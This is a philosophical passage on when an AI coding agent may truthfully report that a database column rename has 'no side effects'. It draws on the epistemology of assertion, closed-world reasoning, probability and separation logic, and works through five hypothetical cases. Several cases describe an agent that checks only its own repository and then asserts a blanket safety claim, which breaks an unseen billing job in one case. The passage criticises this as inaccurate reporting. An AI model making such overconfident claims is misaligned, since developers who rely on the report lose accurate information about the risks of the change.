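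Lasersohn lists "exactly", "all" and "perfectly" as words that reduce the slack. Similarly, an agent that writes "completely safe" leaves itself less room than one that writes "safe". Loose talk can also make a claim stronger. A known problem for Lasersohn's theory, discussed in *Pragmatic halos meet optimality theory*, is that "bent" literally applies to the slightest curve but people use it for a noticeable one. "Dangerous" seems to work the same way, so an agent that answers "no" to "Is this dangerous?" may be denying only a noticeable danger.

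The order in which people say things matters as well. Carter, in *The Dynamics of Loose Talk*, imagines a fridge that contains three eggs, a bottle of beer and half a pot of yoghurt. Someone wondering whether there is enough for dinner can call it empty and then add that it is not completely empty. But "The fridge is not completely empty, but it is empty" sounds wrong. Once someone has raised the exceptions, it is hard to go back to speaking loosely. If the developer has just asked about the billing job, the agent can hardly reply that there are no side effects and later claim that it was speaking loosely.

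The comparison with loose talk also fails for a more basic reason. Lauer's *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* opens with examples in which the speaker knows the exact facts and chooses not to give them. The agent in Case D doesn't know about the billing job, so it can't be choosing to leave it out. Loose talk doesn't always require exact knowledge, since a scout could report that the town is asleep without knowing how many people are still awake. But he would need some reason to think that anyone still awake was harmless, and the agent has no reason to think that about programs it never looked for.

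Philosophers disagree about whether loose talk breaks the truth norm. In *Truth and imprecision*, Armstrong argues that a sentence can have several literal contents at once, so an imprecise speaker can still be literally truthful. Armstrong notes, however, that a man who says 8,000 people attended a rally will often concede that he was wrong if a friend points out that there were 7,998. That concession suggests he said something false.

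Neither view lets a speaker leave out whatever he likes. Stanley and Szabó count an ordinary assertion as successful only if the hearer can identify what the speaker intends to convey. The developer can guess that the agent is ignoring the log, but not that it is ignoring every program outside the repository. An unstated limit therefore helps the agent only if she can work out what it is. Bianchi places the same condition on intentions.

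### Four weaker claims

An agent could instead openly make a weaker claim about its own search, such as "I found none". This is true in Cases B, C and D, and no broken program outside the repository could make it false. It is also true if the agent never looked, but it would then be misleading, because hearers assume that someone who reports finding nothing has made a reasonable search.

"None in this repository" is still a universal negative, but the agent has explicitly limited it to the repository. It is true in Cases B, C and D too. Unlike "I found none", it would be false if the repository contained a side effect that the agent had missed. It doesn't rule out side effects elsewhere, and the developer can see that.

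An agent that says there are "probably no side effects" is still talking about all side effects, but with less confidence. The broken billing job does not prove this claim wrong, since unlikely things happen. But the agent is still claiming that such a job is unlikely, and it has no basis for that if it has no idea whether other teams use the column.

"Probably none will break" is a stronger claim than "each program is probably fine", though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a hundred programs might read the column, and each independently has a 1% chance of breaking. Each is very probably fine, but the chance that they all are is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so "probably none will break" is false.

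"None that matter" means that there may be side effects but all of them are unimportant. A developer would take a loose "no side effects" to mean roughly this. It still covers the whole domain, and it is false in Case D because the invoices matter. It also commits the agent to a judgement about what is important to other teams, whose programs the agent has never seen.

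## Evidence that would cover the whole environment

Suppose the developer asks the agent to prove that its renaming has no side effects on any program that uses the company's database. The agent could sensibly start by showing, one program at a time, that each still works, but these checks alone can't establish the claim, however many programs they cover.

### Knowing when the list is finished

Bertrand Russell explained in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, a series of lectures from 1918, why checking individual cases cannot by itself prove a general claim. Logic books used to recommend a supposedly safe method called complete induction, which meant checking every member of a class. To prove that all men are mortal, one would establish that A is a mortal man, that B is, and so on. Russell objected that this proves nothing about all men unless we know when we have finished. For that we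 need the premise "All men are among those I have enumerated", which is itself a claim about all men.

The agent's argument would run like this:

1. The invoice viewer still works.
2. The sales dashboard still works.
3. The stock report still works.
4. These are all the programs that use the database.
5. Therefore, every program that uses the database still works.

The conclusion doesn't follow without line 4, because lines 1 to 3 could all be true while a billing job was broken somewhere else. Checking five hundred programs instead of three wouldn't change this.

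Russell thought that the completeness of a list was a further fact about the world. He said that someone who had recorded every particular fact in the universe would still have to add: "These that I have chronicled are all the particular facts there are." This metaphysical claim is controversial, and Russell himself had earlier held that the instances alone make a general statement true. But his point about proof doesn't depend on it. Even if three working programs are enough to make the conclusion true, someone who knows only that those three work can't yet infer it.

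We often assume that our observations are complete. A person counting heads in a lecture room assumes that he can see everybody, although, as Russell remarked, there may be people under the tables. Census takers assume that anyone a careful search does not find is not there. Russell held that observation could never prove this assumption, since one would have to observe the people one had failed to observe.

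That may be right about proof, but observation can at least show how good a search is. Suppose one search of the company's systems finds 40 programs that use the database. A separate search, by a different method, finds 30, and 24 of them are among the 40. The second search found 60% of the programs on the first list. If it finds about 60% of all such programs, there are about 50 in total. Together the searches found 46, so about four are probably still missing. Census offices use a similar method to estimate how many people they missed. The method fails for programs that neither search could reach, so an agent that searches one repository twice learns nothing about programs outside it.

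A list can also be complete because of how it was made. The version-control system determines which files belong to a repository, so an agent that gets its list of files from that system gets all of them. Suppose that the database refuses any connection without a password and that its administrator has issued eleven passwords. The agent can then check all eleven holders. This would put it in roughly the position of Case A, where it has a complete record of every program that reads the column. It still relies on the general premise that the database refuses all other connections, but engineers can inspect the one mechanism that makes this premise true. But a program with a password might copy the column into a spreadsheet every night, and a program without one might read the spreadsheet.

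### Completeness by assumption

A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. train in the timetable concludes that there isn't one, although no line of the timetable rules it out. The traveller is making what Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the closed-world assumption: if we can't prove a simple positive statement, such as "a train leaves at 3 a.m.", from what the database contains, we take it to be false. Under the open-world assumption, which Reiter also described, the only answers are those we can prove from the database.

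Suppose the company keeps a catalogue of its programs and the columns that each one uses, and the payroll program's entry doesn't mention the renamed column. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown whether the program uses that column, while under the closed-world assumption, it doesn't. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that the second answer requires the recorded information to cover all the cases in which the statement would be true. The closed-world reasoner has therefore assumed Russell's missing premise.

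The agent in Case D, where an unlisted billing job breaks, would need one more assumption. The catalogue has no entry for the billing job, so nobody consulting it would think to ask whether the job uses the column. The agent would have to assume that the individuals in the database are all and only the ones that exist, which Reiter (1981) called domain closure in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. With both assumptions, the agent can derive that no program outside the repository uses the column. The derivation is valid, but its conclusion is false because the billing job uses the column.

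Unlike an ordinary deduction, a conclusion reached in this way may no longer follow when we add premises. If someone adds the billing job to the catalogue, the agent can no longer derive that nothing else uses the column. The closed-world assumption can even contradict the data. Suppose an audit shows that either the payroll program or the billing job uses the column, but not which. Nobody can prove that the payroll program uses it or that the billing job does, so the assumption implies that neither does, which contradicts the audit. Reiter showed that such contradictions can arise, though not in Horn databases, which can't hold an "either … or" of this kind.

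It is still reasonable to assume that a timetable lists every train, because we know something about how railways produce timetables. A railway wants passengers, so it has good reason to list all its trains, and travellers would soon notice if it left some out. An agent has no comparable reason to treat its own repository as a complete catalogue of the company's programs.

### What an action leaves alone

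AI researchers ran into a related difficulty when they tried to describe actions in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who named it the frame problem in 1969, wanted to prove that a man could get into conversation with a friend by looking up the friend's number and dialling it. The proof failed because no premise guaranteed that a man who has a telephone still has it after he opens the phone book. They could add that premise, but a full description would need one for every property that each action leaves unchanged. With 50 actions and 1,000 properties, that could mean 50,000 premises.

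As a way out, they considered writing down only what each action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same. They also considered reasoning about what normally happens. People who dial a number normally get through, so this man will probably get through, unless there is a statement on file that, for example, the telephone system is out of order. This idea appealed to them because nobody can list every possible exception in advance. The page might be missing from the phone book, someone might have inked out the entry, or the friend might have just fallen ill.

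Reiter classed both the presumption of no change and the closed-world assumption as default reasoning. Both spare a programmer from writing an enormous description, which was the problem that McCarthy and Hayes had set out to solve. But a description's convenience is not evidence that it is correct. If an agent represents its action as "renames the column and changes nothing else", and then reports that nothing else changed, it is only repeating its presumption.

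The presumption also applies only to properties that the agent represents. An agent whose model includes a billing job can presume that the job will keep working, and might think to check it. In Case D the agent's model has no billing job, so the agent has neither checked the job nor made an assumption about it specifically.

### How much a passing test is worth

The agent in Cases B, C and D made one relevant observation, that the tests passed. The philosopher Elliott Sober assesses evidence by comparing likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what we observed, and an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.

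Leaving aside false alarms, the tests will pass if the action has no side effect. If it has one, and the tests have a probability *d* of catching it, they will pass with probability 1 − *d*. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that there is no side effect by 1/(1 − *d*). If the tests catch nine side effects in ten, this factor is 10. If they could not have caught the side effect at all, the factor is 1 and the pass is no evidence. The same pass can therefore be good evidence against one kind of side effect and no evidence against another.

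A worked example shows what happens when the tests can detect some side effects and not others. Suppose that before the tests run, there is a 6% chance that the renaming has a side effect inside the repository, a 4% chance that it has one outside, and a 90% chance that it has none. For simplicity, exactly one of these is true. The tests catch 90% of the faults inside the repository and none of those outside. The probability of each possibility together with a pass is:

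- a side effect inside: 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006
- a side effect outside: 0.04 × 1 = 0.040
- no side effect: 0.90 × 1 = 0.900

These add up to 0.946, the overall probability that the tests pass. Dividing each figure by 0.946 gives the probabilities the agent should assign after the tests pass. The last column shows the same calculation for perfect tests, which catch every fault inside the repository.

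| Possibility | Before the tests | After a pass | After a pass on perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect inside the repository | 6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Side effect outside it | 4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| No side effect | 90% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

Passing the tests cuts the chance of a side effect by about half, from 10% to 4.9%, but it makes a side effect outside the repository slightly more likely. This is because a pass nearly rules out a side effect inside the repository, and the probability removed from that possibility is divided between the other two, a side effect outside the repository and no side effect at all. The share of the risk that lies outside the repository therefore rises from 40% to 87%. If the tests caught every side effect inside the repository, all of the risk remaining after a pass would lie outside it.

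Further testing inside the repository cannot reduce the risk of a side effect outside it. The odds of an outside side effect versus no side effect start at 4 to 90 and stay there however good the tests are, because the tests are certain to pass in either case. Even perfect tests therefore leave a risk of 4/94, or about 4.3%. Whether a 95.7% probability is enough to assert "no side effects" depends on how strict a norm of assertion one accepts.

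An imperfect check of what the tests don't cover helps much more than perfecting the tests. Suppose the agent keeps its imperfect tests but also asks the other teams about the column, which would reveal 80% of outside side effects. If they report no problem, the figure for an outside side effect falls from 0.040 to 0.008, the total falls to 0.914, and the chance that there is no side effect rises to 98.5%. That rise is over five times what the agent would gain by making its tests perfect.

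All of these results depend on the initial 4% chance of an outside side effect, which the tests don't provide. If that chance were 20%, with 6% for an inside side effect and 74% for none, perfect tests would leave a risk of 20/94, or about 21%. The company could estimate the chance from its history. If 8 of its last 200 renamings broke another team's program, 4% is a reasonable starting point for the next one, provided that it resembles the others. An agent that has never seen such a history would have to make up a number.

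One might object that scientists who study the distant past, such as palaeogeologists, often draw conclusions from missing evidence that they typically had little hope of finding. Brewer raises this difficulty in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* for what he calls the Probabilistic View, on which absence of evidence counts when we would strongly expect to find evidence. He proposes that these scientists' appeals to missing evidence are warranted because they provide a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses.

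The likelihood calculation can account for part of this. A search with only a 5% chance of finding something that is there still favours absence, by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Twenty such searches would favour it by a factor of about 2.8 if they were independent, but running the same tests twenty times adds little to the first run. Brewer's proposal supports a different use of silence. An agent that finds nothing in the repository might well then ask whether its tests could have detected a broken billing job and who else has access to the database. Finding nothing is then a good reason to keep looking, which an agent has stopped doing when it reports "no side effects".

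### "I would have heard"

A developer may be confident that no other team uses a column because somebody would have told her if one did. Sanford Goldberg discusses the same reasoning about the news in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*. A fan who worries that her team will trade its star player can reasonably take the absence of any report as a sign that it hasn't done so yet. But when Goldberg told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades, the friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard about it, although the news had given it relatively little coverage.

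Goldberg calls a belief that someone forms in this way coverage-supported, using "coverage" in the newspaper sense. Bayruns García sets out Goldberg's theory in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, with the example of a woman in Manhattan who overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses it, since the *New York Times* would have reported such a thing. For her belief to be knowledge, five conditions must hold, together with a further one that excludes certain kinds of luck. They carry over easily to the belief that no other team uses a column:

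| Condition | What it requires | For the column |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Someone is disposed to report on such matters | Teams have a place to announce which columns they use |
| Reliable coverage | The source reliably finds out and publishes | Teams hardly ever forget to announce one |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had enough time | A team that used the column would have announced it by now |
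| Silence | No report has arrived | The agent has seen no announcement about this column |
| Receptivity | The person would come across a report if there were one | The agent can read the announcements, and does |

Silence is the easiest condition to satisfy, since someone with no sources satisfies it. In Cases B, C and D, the agent relied only on the repository and its tests. It had heard nothing about other teams' programs, but it had no source from which it would have heard about them.

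The condition about time is a particular problem for agents because they usually write their reports within minutes of making a change. If the billing job runs at night, nobody could have complained about it yet. If it runs on the last day of the month, even a week without complaints is very weak evidence. The agent would have better grounds for saying "This had no side effects" after the invoices had gone out and the finance team had had time to look at them.

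Coverage can also be reliable on some subjects and not on others. Bayruns García imagines Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, who hears from a colleague that the police keep stopping black drivers in the colleague's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects this because he thinks his newspaper would have reported it. The colleague is right, and the paper hasn't reported the stops because of the same racial injustice the colleague is describing. Jim could have trusted the same paper about baseball. A company's monitoring can be uneven in a similar way, though less gravely. An alarm system may reliably report every program crash and still give no sign that a program is sending invoices for the wrong amount.

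Goldberg sets a different requirement for a belief to be justified, even if it isn't knowledge. The person must be sensitive to whether social conditions make the five conditions likely to hold, but not all five need to hold on this occasion. If the *New York Times* couldn't report on wars during the hour when the woman in Manhattan was thinking, she would still be justified in believing that Canada hadn't declared war, though she wouldn't know it. Case E, where the agent relies on a record with a fault that nobody could have noticed, is similar. If the company's records are generally reliable and the agent has good reason to think so, it can be justified in trusting this one, even though its conclusion is false. The agent in Case D has no such defence, because it had no reason to think that anyone would have told it about the billing job.

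### A proof that nothing else changed

Under the right conditions, one can prove that an action leaves the rest of the environment unchanged without examining the rest of the environment. The best example is separation logic, a method for reasoning about computer memory that John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000.

The method uses statements of the form {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of program and P and Q describe memory. The statement means that if P is true when C starts, C will not try to use memory that it has no right to, and if C finishes, Q will then be true. The symbol * means "and, in a separate part of memory". So P * R is true if we can divide the memory into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The frame rule is:

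> From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, provided that C modifies no variable free in R.

If C works correctly in the memory that P describes, it also works correctly when there is more memory, and whatever was true of the additional memory remains true.

Suppose a memory has two cells, at addresses *x* and *y*, and each holds the number 3. We write *x* ↦ 3 for "the cell at address *x* holds 3". A program stores 7 at address *x*.

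1. Considering only the first cell, we can prove {*x* ↦ 3} store 7 at *x* {*x* ↦ 7}.
2. Let R be the statement *y* ↦ 3. The program changes what is in a cell, but it doesn't change the variable *y*, so the proviso holds.
3. The frame rule gives {*x* ↦ 3 * *y* ↦ 3} store 7 at *x* {*x* ↦ 7 * *y* ↦ 3}.

The second cell still holds 3, and nobody had to check it. The separating symbol is essential because, with an ordinary "and", *x* and *y* might be two names for one cell, and storing 7 at *x* would also change the value at *y*. The proviso is needed because the program could otherwise make *y* refer to some other address. "The cell at address *y* holds 3" would then be a statement about a different cell, which might hold anything.

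R could also describe a million cells, or cells that nobody has listed. The rule avoids Russell's difficulty because its general premise is about the program, not the rest of memory. Proving {P} C {Q} requires showing that C never touches a cell outside the part of memory that P describes, except for new cells it allocates. That proof covers all the other cells, whatever they are, so it is a much stronger basis for claiming "no side effects" than a search that found none.

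But the conclusion is about the formal model, in which memory cells change only when a program writes to them. On some real chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The model also leaves out the program's running time and electricity use, so the proof is still valid if the program is so slow that another one misses a deadline.

The renamed column shows a more ordinary gap. Suppose that P describes the part of the database that stores the column's name, C is the renaming, and R describes everything else, including the billing job's code. The frame rule correctly shows that R is still true afterwards, because the code has not changed. But the job breaks because it looks for the old name, which no longer exists.

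One could try to protect the billing job by adding its requirement, "the column has its old name", to R. But P already describes the place where the name is stored, and P and R may not overlap, so no memory could satisfy P * R. Anyone who tried to apply the result to the real database would discover the conflict before renaming anything. A good proof would reveal the fault in Case D this way only if someone had written down what the billing job needs, and the agent in Case D didn't know the job existed.

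## The knowledge norm

A developer who reads "This has no side effects" can ask the agent, "How do you know?" The agent said nothing about knowing anything, yet her question is perfectly in order. Williamson's rule would explain why:

> One must: assert that p only if one knows that p.

Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority to give it. A passer-by who shouts "Halt!" at a platoon has still given a command, even though he has no authority over the soldiers. On this view, a speaker's authority to assert something comes from knowing it, and a listener who asks "How do you know?" is asking her to show that she has this authority.

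### Challenges and retreats

Benton's *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* defends the rule mainly by pointing to how people talk. When people challenge a speaker, gently or roughly, they often refer to her knowledge. "How do you know?" presupposes that she knows, "Do you know that?" leaves it open, and "You don't know that!" denies it. Someone who can't say whether a meeting has moved answers "I don't know", although the question was about the meeting, not about her. Hedges also fit the pattern. It is natural to say "Perhaps Amia went home early, but I don't know that she did", and odd to say "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know she did." If people hedge when they lack knowledge, a speaker who doesn't hedge suggests that she has it.

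People usually answer "How do you know?" by giving their evidence, so the question might be only a request for reasons. Kelp and Simion reply that we should expect this answer under the knowledge norm, because giving evidence is a good way to show that you know. They also propose a test. If no rule requires something, a person criticised for not doing it can answer "So what?" For example, an Uno player can say this when criticised for not calling "Duo" with three cards left. A speaker can't say it in reply to "You don't know that!", which suggests that a rule requires speakers to know what they assert.

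The agent seems to be in the same position. Suppose the developer says, "You don't know that. You only looked in this repository." Even in Cases B and C, where nothing broke, "So what?" would be a poor answer. This counts against the view that truth is all that matters, but it doesn't show that the agent needed knowledge, because the developer is also pointing out that the agent lacked evidence.

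The agent might instead answer, "There is good reason to think it has no side effects." Kelp and Simion would call this a retreat. In their example, someone who retreats from "Global warming is happening" to "There is good reason to believe it is" can't later argue from the original claim as if everyone had accepted it. Likewise, after the agent retreats, the developer can't cite the agent as having established that there are no side effects.

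### Moore's paradox

Moore noticed that it is as odd to deny knowing what one has just asserted as to deny believing it. An agent's version would be:

> It has no side effects, but I don't know whether it does.

This isn't a contradiction. In Case B it would be true, if the agent there lacks knowledge, because nothing broke. But a developer who read it wouldn't know whether to release the change. The knowledge norm explains what is wrong with it as follows:

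1. Suppose the agent knows the whole sentence.
2. Then it knows the first half, that the action has no side effects.
3. It also knows the second half. Nobody can know something false, so it is true that the agent doesn't know whether there are side effects.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the agent can't know the whole sentence.

If speakers may assert only what they know, the agent may never assert "It has no side effects but I don't know that." It can still use those words without asserting them, as in "If it has no side effects but I don't know that, I will waste an afternoon checking."

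Benton points out that a conversation can produce the same clash. Suppose the agent reports no side effects, the developer asks how it knows, and it answers, "I don't know, but there are none." The knowledge norm explains why her question was fair and why the answer is unacceptable. Defenders of weaker norms explain Moore's sentences in other ways, which are discussed along with those norms.

A report can come close to the paradox without using the word "know". Suppose an agent writes, "This has no side effects. I have not checked whether other programs use the column." The two sentences are consistent, and the agent might know both to be true if another team had told it about their programs. Without such a source, the second sentence takes away the reader's reason to rely on the first.

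### The lottery ticket and the newspaper

Someone who holds one of 20 million tickets in a lottery with one winner can say that her ticket is almost certainly a loser. But DeRose (1996) observes in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* that it seems wrong for her to say flatly "It's a loser" before she has heard the result. Someone who has read in the morning paper that the Bulls beat the Knicks 95–83 can simply say that the Bulls won. Newspapers sometimes print a score the wrong way round, and DeRose thinks such a mistake is more likely than a win in this lottery. So the difference between the two cases can't be that the newspaper reader is more likely to be right.

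DeRose says that we tend to deny that people know something when we think they would believe it even if it were false. The ticket holder would believe her ticket had lost even if it had won, because a winning ticket looks like any other until someone announces the number. The newspaper reader wouldn't still believe the Bulls had won if they had lost, because the paper would probably have reported the loss. This also explains why the ticket holder can say "It's a loser" after hearing different numbers on the radio. The announcer might have misread them, but if the ticket holder had won, she would probably have heard her own number.

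DeRose gives two further cases against a more obvious explanation, which is that somebody has to win the lottery. In the first, a billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws from 100 million numbers, so there is a 99% chance that nobody wins. The ticket holders still can't flatly say that they have lost. In the second, a newspaper adopts a printing process that is more accurate overall but reverses all the scores in exactly one copy of each edition, out of more than a million. One copy is now certain to be misleading, but readers would go on saying "The Bulls won."

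Suppose an agent knows that 8 of the company's last 200 renamings broke another team's program, and it reports "no side effects" because the other 96% had none. It is in much the same position as the ticket holder, because it would have the same statistics and make the same report even if this renaming were going to break a program. Running the repository's tests again is like rereading the number on one's own ticket, since the tests can't detect side effects elsewhere. A complete record of the programs that read the column is more like the newspaper, because it would have listed the billing job if the job had used the column.

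The agent is in a worse position than the ticket holder. Its chance of being wrong is 1 in 25, compared with her 1 in 20 million, and it can often ask the other teams, whereas she has to wait for the draw. But the comparison may not hold if the agent has information about this particular column. An agent that created the column five minutes ago and has shown it to nobody isn't relying on what usually happens to renamed columns.

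John Hawthorne gives another reason to deny that the ticket holder knows that her ticket will lose. Hill and Schechter explain it in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief* with a lottery of 1,000 tickets in which ticket 1,000 will win. If the holder of ticket 1 knows from the odds that it will lose, she can know the same about each ticket up to 999, since her evidence is the same. She could then deduce from this that ticket 1,000 will win, which is absurd. Similarly, if an agent could know from the statistics alone that each of its next 200 renamings was harmless, it could know that all 200 were. But on those statistics it should expect about eight to break something.

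Hill and Schechter reject the combining step because small risks add up. Two claims that each have a probability of 0.9 may have only a 0.8 probability of both being true. Rejecting the step lets them say that someone can know her lottery ticket will lose, and they are tempted to say so.

Their reply preserves some knowledge of single claims but makes blanket claims harder to know. An agent that checks hundreds of programs one by one might know that each works without knowing that they all do. The agent in Case A avoids this problem because it relied on one complete record rather than separate checks.

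Benton gives lottery claims less weight than the conversational evidence because some people don't feel strongly that such claims are improper, including Turri, who also defends the knowledge norm. Defenders of other norms also have their own explanations of why the claims sound wrong.

### Judging the five cases

The agent in Case A has a complete record showing that no outside program reads the column. If the record is reliable, the agent knows that the change is safe and may say so. In Cases D and E, the change breaks the billing job or an unrecorded program, so the claim that it is safe is false. Nobody can know a falsehood, so both reports violate the norm, however good the evidence was in Case E.

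In Case B the claim is true because another team retired the billing job last week. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published examples of people who have a true belief and good reasons for it but don't seem to know, because they are right by luck. In a later example, which Kelp and Simion discuss, a woman called Wendy drives through countryside full of fake barn fronts. She happens to look at the only real barn and says that there was a barn in the field. She is right, and her eyesight is good, but many philosophers deny that she knows, because she would have said the same about any of the fakes.

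Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and Williamson have defended versions of a condition that would explain this. We can call it the not-easily-false condition:

> S knows that p only if p is true in every situation close to the actual one in which S believes that p on the same basis.

Wendy fails it because she could easily have been looking at a fake. The agent in Case B fails it too, because the same report would have been false two weeks earlier. The agent therefore doesn't know that the change is safe, so its report breaks the norm even though the report is true.

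Case B may not strictly be a Gettier case, because the people in Gettier's examples had good reasons for their beliefs, while this agent had hardly any evidence about programs outside the repository. In a purer example, someone accidentally leaves the billing job out of a normally reliable catalogue, and an agent consults the catalogue a week after the job is retired. That agent has good reasons for a true claim but is still right by luck.

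DeRose's test is whether the speaker would still believe the claim if it were false, whereas the not-easily-false condition concerns whether the claim could easily be false, given that she believes it. The two can give different results. Suppose the agent in Case A believes that its record has no undetectable fault. It would believe this even if there were one, so the belief fails DeRose's test. But if such faults are very far-fetched, the belief could not easily have been false, so it meets the not-easily-false condition.

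Case C is the hardest to judge. No outside program has ever read the column, and none was ever likely to, so the claim is true in every nearby situation and seems to satisfy the condition.

However, the condition can't be quite right. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether 1,013 is a prime number, and the result is "prime". 1,013 is necessarily prime, so her belief could not have been false, but she still doesn't know it. The usual repair is to ask whether her method could easily have led her to a false belief about a similar question. It could, because a coin toss could just as easily have led her to believe that 1,015 is prime.

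The verdict on Case C then depends on how we describe the agent's method. If the method was to infer from these tests that this column is unused elsewhere, it could not easily have gone wrong, but if it was to infer from one repository to a whole company, it often goes wrong, as in Case D. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because the same piece of reasoning is an instance of many methods, some more reliable than others.

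One way to choose between the descriptions is to ask what else the agent would have said on similar evidence. If it would have called any renaming safe once the repository's tests passed, the broader description fits, and the agent doesn't know that this renaming is safe. An agent that relied on a consistently followed company rule against sharing this team's tables would have used a better method, which seldom leads to error. DeRose's test also counts against the agent in Case C, because it would have made the same claim even if another program had used the column. So its report probably breaks the norm too, though someone who insists on the narrower description can still deny this.

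### Excuses and the meaning of "proper"

The agent in Case E broke the norm, but Williamson and Benton can excuse it, because nobody could have noticed the fault in the record and the agent had every reason to think that it knew. Defenders of the norm excuse the woman who mistook foam for snow in the same way.

The agents in Cases B, C and D have no such excuse. They could tell from their own records that they had looked at only one repository, so they had no good reason to think they knew about the rest of the company. Since their grounds were the same, they were equally careless, although only the agent in Case D did harm.

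Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that some speakers who don't know what they assert are not open to criticism "in any relevant sense". If so, they don't need an excuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lackey, Gerken and Jonathan Kvanvig among those who complain that the appeal to excuses multiplies senses of "proper" or is too general. Under the knowledge norm, the report in Case E is improper in one sense and proper in another. A critic can reasonably ask why we need the first sense if the agent did everything we could ask of it. Hill and Schechter also say they know of no practice of criticising people who speak falsely on good evidence.

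Kelp and Simion disagree about the practice. We can tell the woman in the snow example, "That's false! What you are seeing is just foam", and she would naturally reply, "I'm sorry, I didn't know that." They take her apology as a sign that she broke a rule. Yet we might correct her just because we don't want anyone to keep believing that it has snowed, and people often apologise for harmless mistakes.

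Benton suspects that the critics confuse having an excuse with keeping the rule. In experiments by Turri and Peter Blouw, about half of participants denied that a blameless rule-breaker had broken any rule, even though the story made clear that he had. This result weakens the critics' intuitions as evidence, but it doesn't show that the knowledge norm is the rule that the speakers in their examples broke.

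Both senses are useful, at least for a software team. After the failure in Case E, the team should withdraw the report and correct the record, but it has no reason to change how the agent works. After Case D, it should also make the agent check more or claim less.

### Possibilities too remote to matter

The knowledge norm may seem to forbid every blanket claim, because some remote side effect is always possible. Hawthorne's car example, which Hill and Schechter discuss, illustrates the argument. A man who parked his car this morning says that it is in the car park. If it is there, nobody has stolen it. But he can't rule out a theft, so he doesn't seem to know that nobody has stolen it. If he doesn't know that, it is hard to see how he can know where his car is.

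The same argument applies to Case A. The agent claims to know that nothing will break, which implies that no program is missing from its record. But the agent can't absolutely rule out a missing program. So perhaps it doesn't know that the change is safe, in which case the norm forbids even the best-supported report.

Fred Dretske replied to arguments like this that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives to it. A visitor looking at a zebra in a zoo can know that it is a zebra, although she can't tell it from a cleverly painted mule. Dretske concluded that she doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule, even though she knows that zebras aren't mules. On this view, the agent in Case A can know that nothing will break without knowing that its record has no hidden fault.

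DeRose, whose account of lotteries is close to Dretske's, finds this consequence "strongly counter-intuitive". It is tempting because readers of the newspaper that prints one copy per edition with the scores reversed seem to know that the Bulls won, but not that their copy isn't the reversed one. It is hard to accept because it sounds terrible to say, "The Bulls won, though for all I know this is the copy with the scores reversed."

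David Lewis tried to avoid this result in his 1996 paper *Elusive Knowledge*. He proposed that someone knows a claim if her evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Under his rules, we may never ignore a possibility that is in fact the case, or one strikingly similar to it, but we may normally ignore the chance that memory or testimony has failed. We also cannot ignore a possibility we are paying attention to, so merely mentioning painted mules can take away the visitor's knowledge.

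On Lewis's account, the agent in Case A may properly ignore hidden faults in its record until someone raises them. The agents in Cases D and E may not properly ignore the program that breaks, because it exists. Nor may the agent in Case B properly ignore the possibility that a program is reading the column now, because that is very similar to what was happening only last week. Case C is again less clear, since it depends on whether a company where other teams read some columns is similar enough to one where they read this column.

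Lewis's view is a form of contextualism. In *Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, Turri defines contextualism as the view that the truth conditions of a sentence like "She knows that p" depend on the context. DeRose, also a contextualist, applies this to assertion. What speakers may properly assert seems to vary with the conversation, so if they may assert only what they know, DeRose argues, the standard for knowing must vary too. "The change is safe" might then be a proper report in an ordinary conversation about the release, but not after someone has asked about faults in the record.

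*How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist*, a reply to DeRose, claims that this argument uses "warranted assertability" in two senses. Someone who thinks the standard for knowledge is fixed can still accept Williamson's rule and say that practical and conversational considerations affect how closely speakers need to follow it.

Contextualism also complicates written reports, because the reader's standard for knowledge may differ from the writer's. A developer may read the agent's summary weeks later, while investigating a failure, when she takes many more possibilities seriously than the agent did. If the standard was set when the agent wrote the summary, the summary may have been a proper assertion even though she can't treat it as something the agent knew. A list of what the agent checked would still be useful to her.

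None of these replies helps the agent much if the possibility it ignored was ordinary. Companies share databases so that several programs can read the same data. In this company, other teams' programs have broken after 4% of renamings, so a developer who asks about them isn't like a sceptic who asks about painted mules. She would be right to take the possibility seriously even if nobody had mentioned it.

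An agent can ignore the possibility of an unseen program only if something makes that possibility remote. For example, if a database accepts connections only from holders of eleven passwords, and the agent has checked all eleven, it can ignore the possibility of a twelfth program. It can usually also ignore the possibility that a fault in the memory chips will change a neighbouring piece of data. The knowledge norm therefore allows blanket claims, but the agent needs evidence about the ordinary ways such claims can be false.

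### Being in a position to know

The knowledge norm requires the speaker to believe what she says, and it is unclear whether AI agents have beliefs. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, proposes a variant that drops this requirement:

> Assert p only if you are in a position to know it.

Willard-Kyle describes a boy called Jimmy who has good evidence that Santa Claus doesn't exist but can't quite stop believing in him, perhaps because he is afraid of getting no presents. When his younger brother asks, Jimmy says, "There is no Santa." He doesn't fully believe this, so he doesn't know it, and his assertion breaks Williamson's rule. But his evidence is good enough for knowledge, and someone with the same evidence and fewer worries would know. Willard-Kyle thinks Jimmy's assertion is proper, though it may have been unkind to tell his brother.

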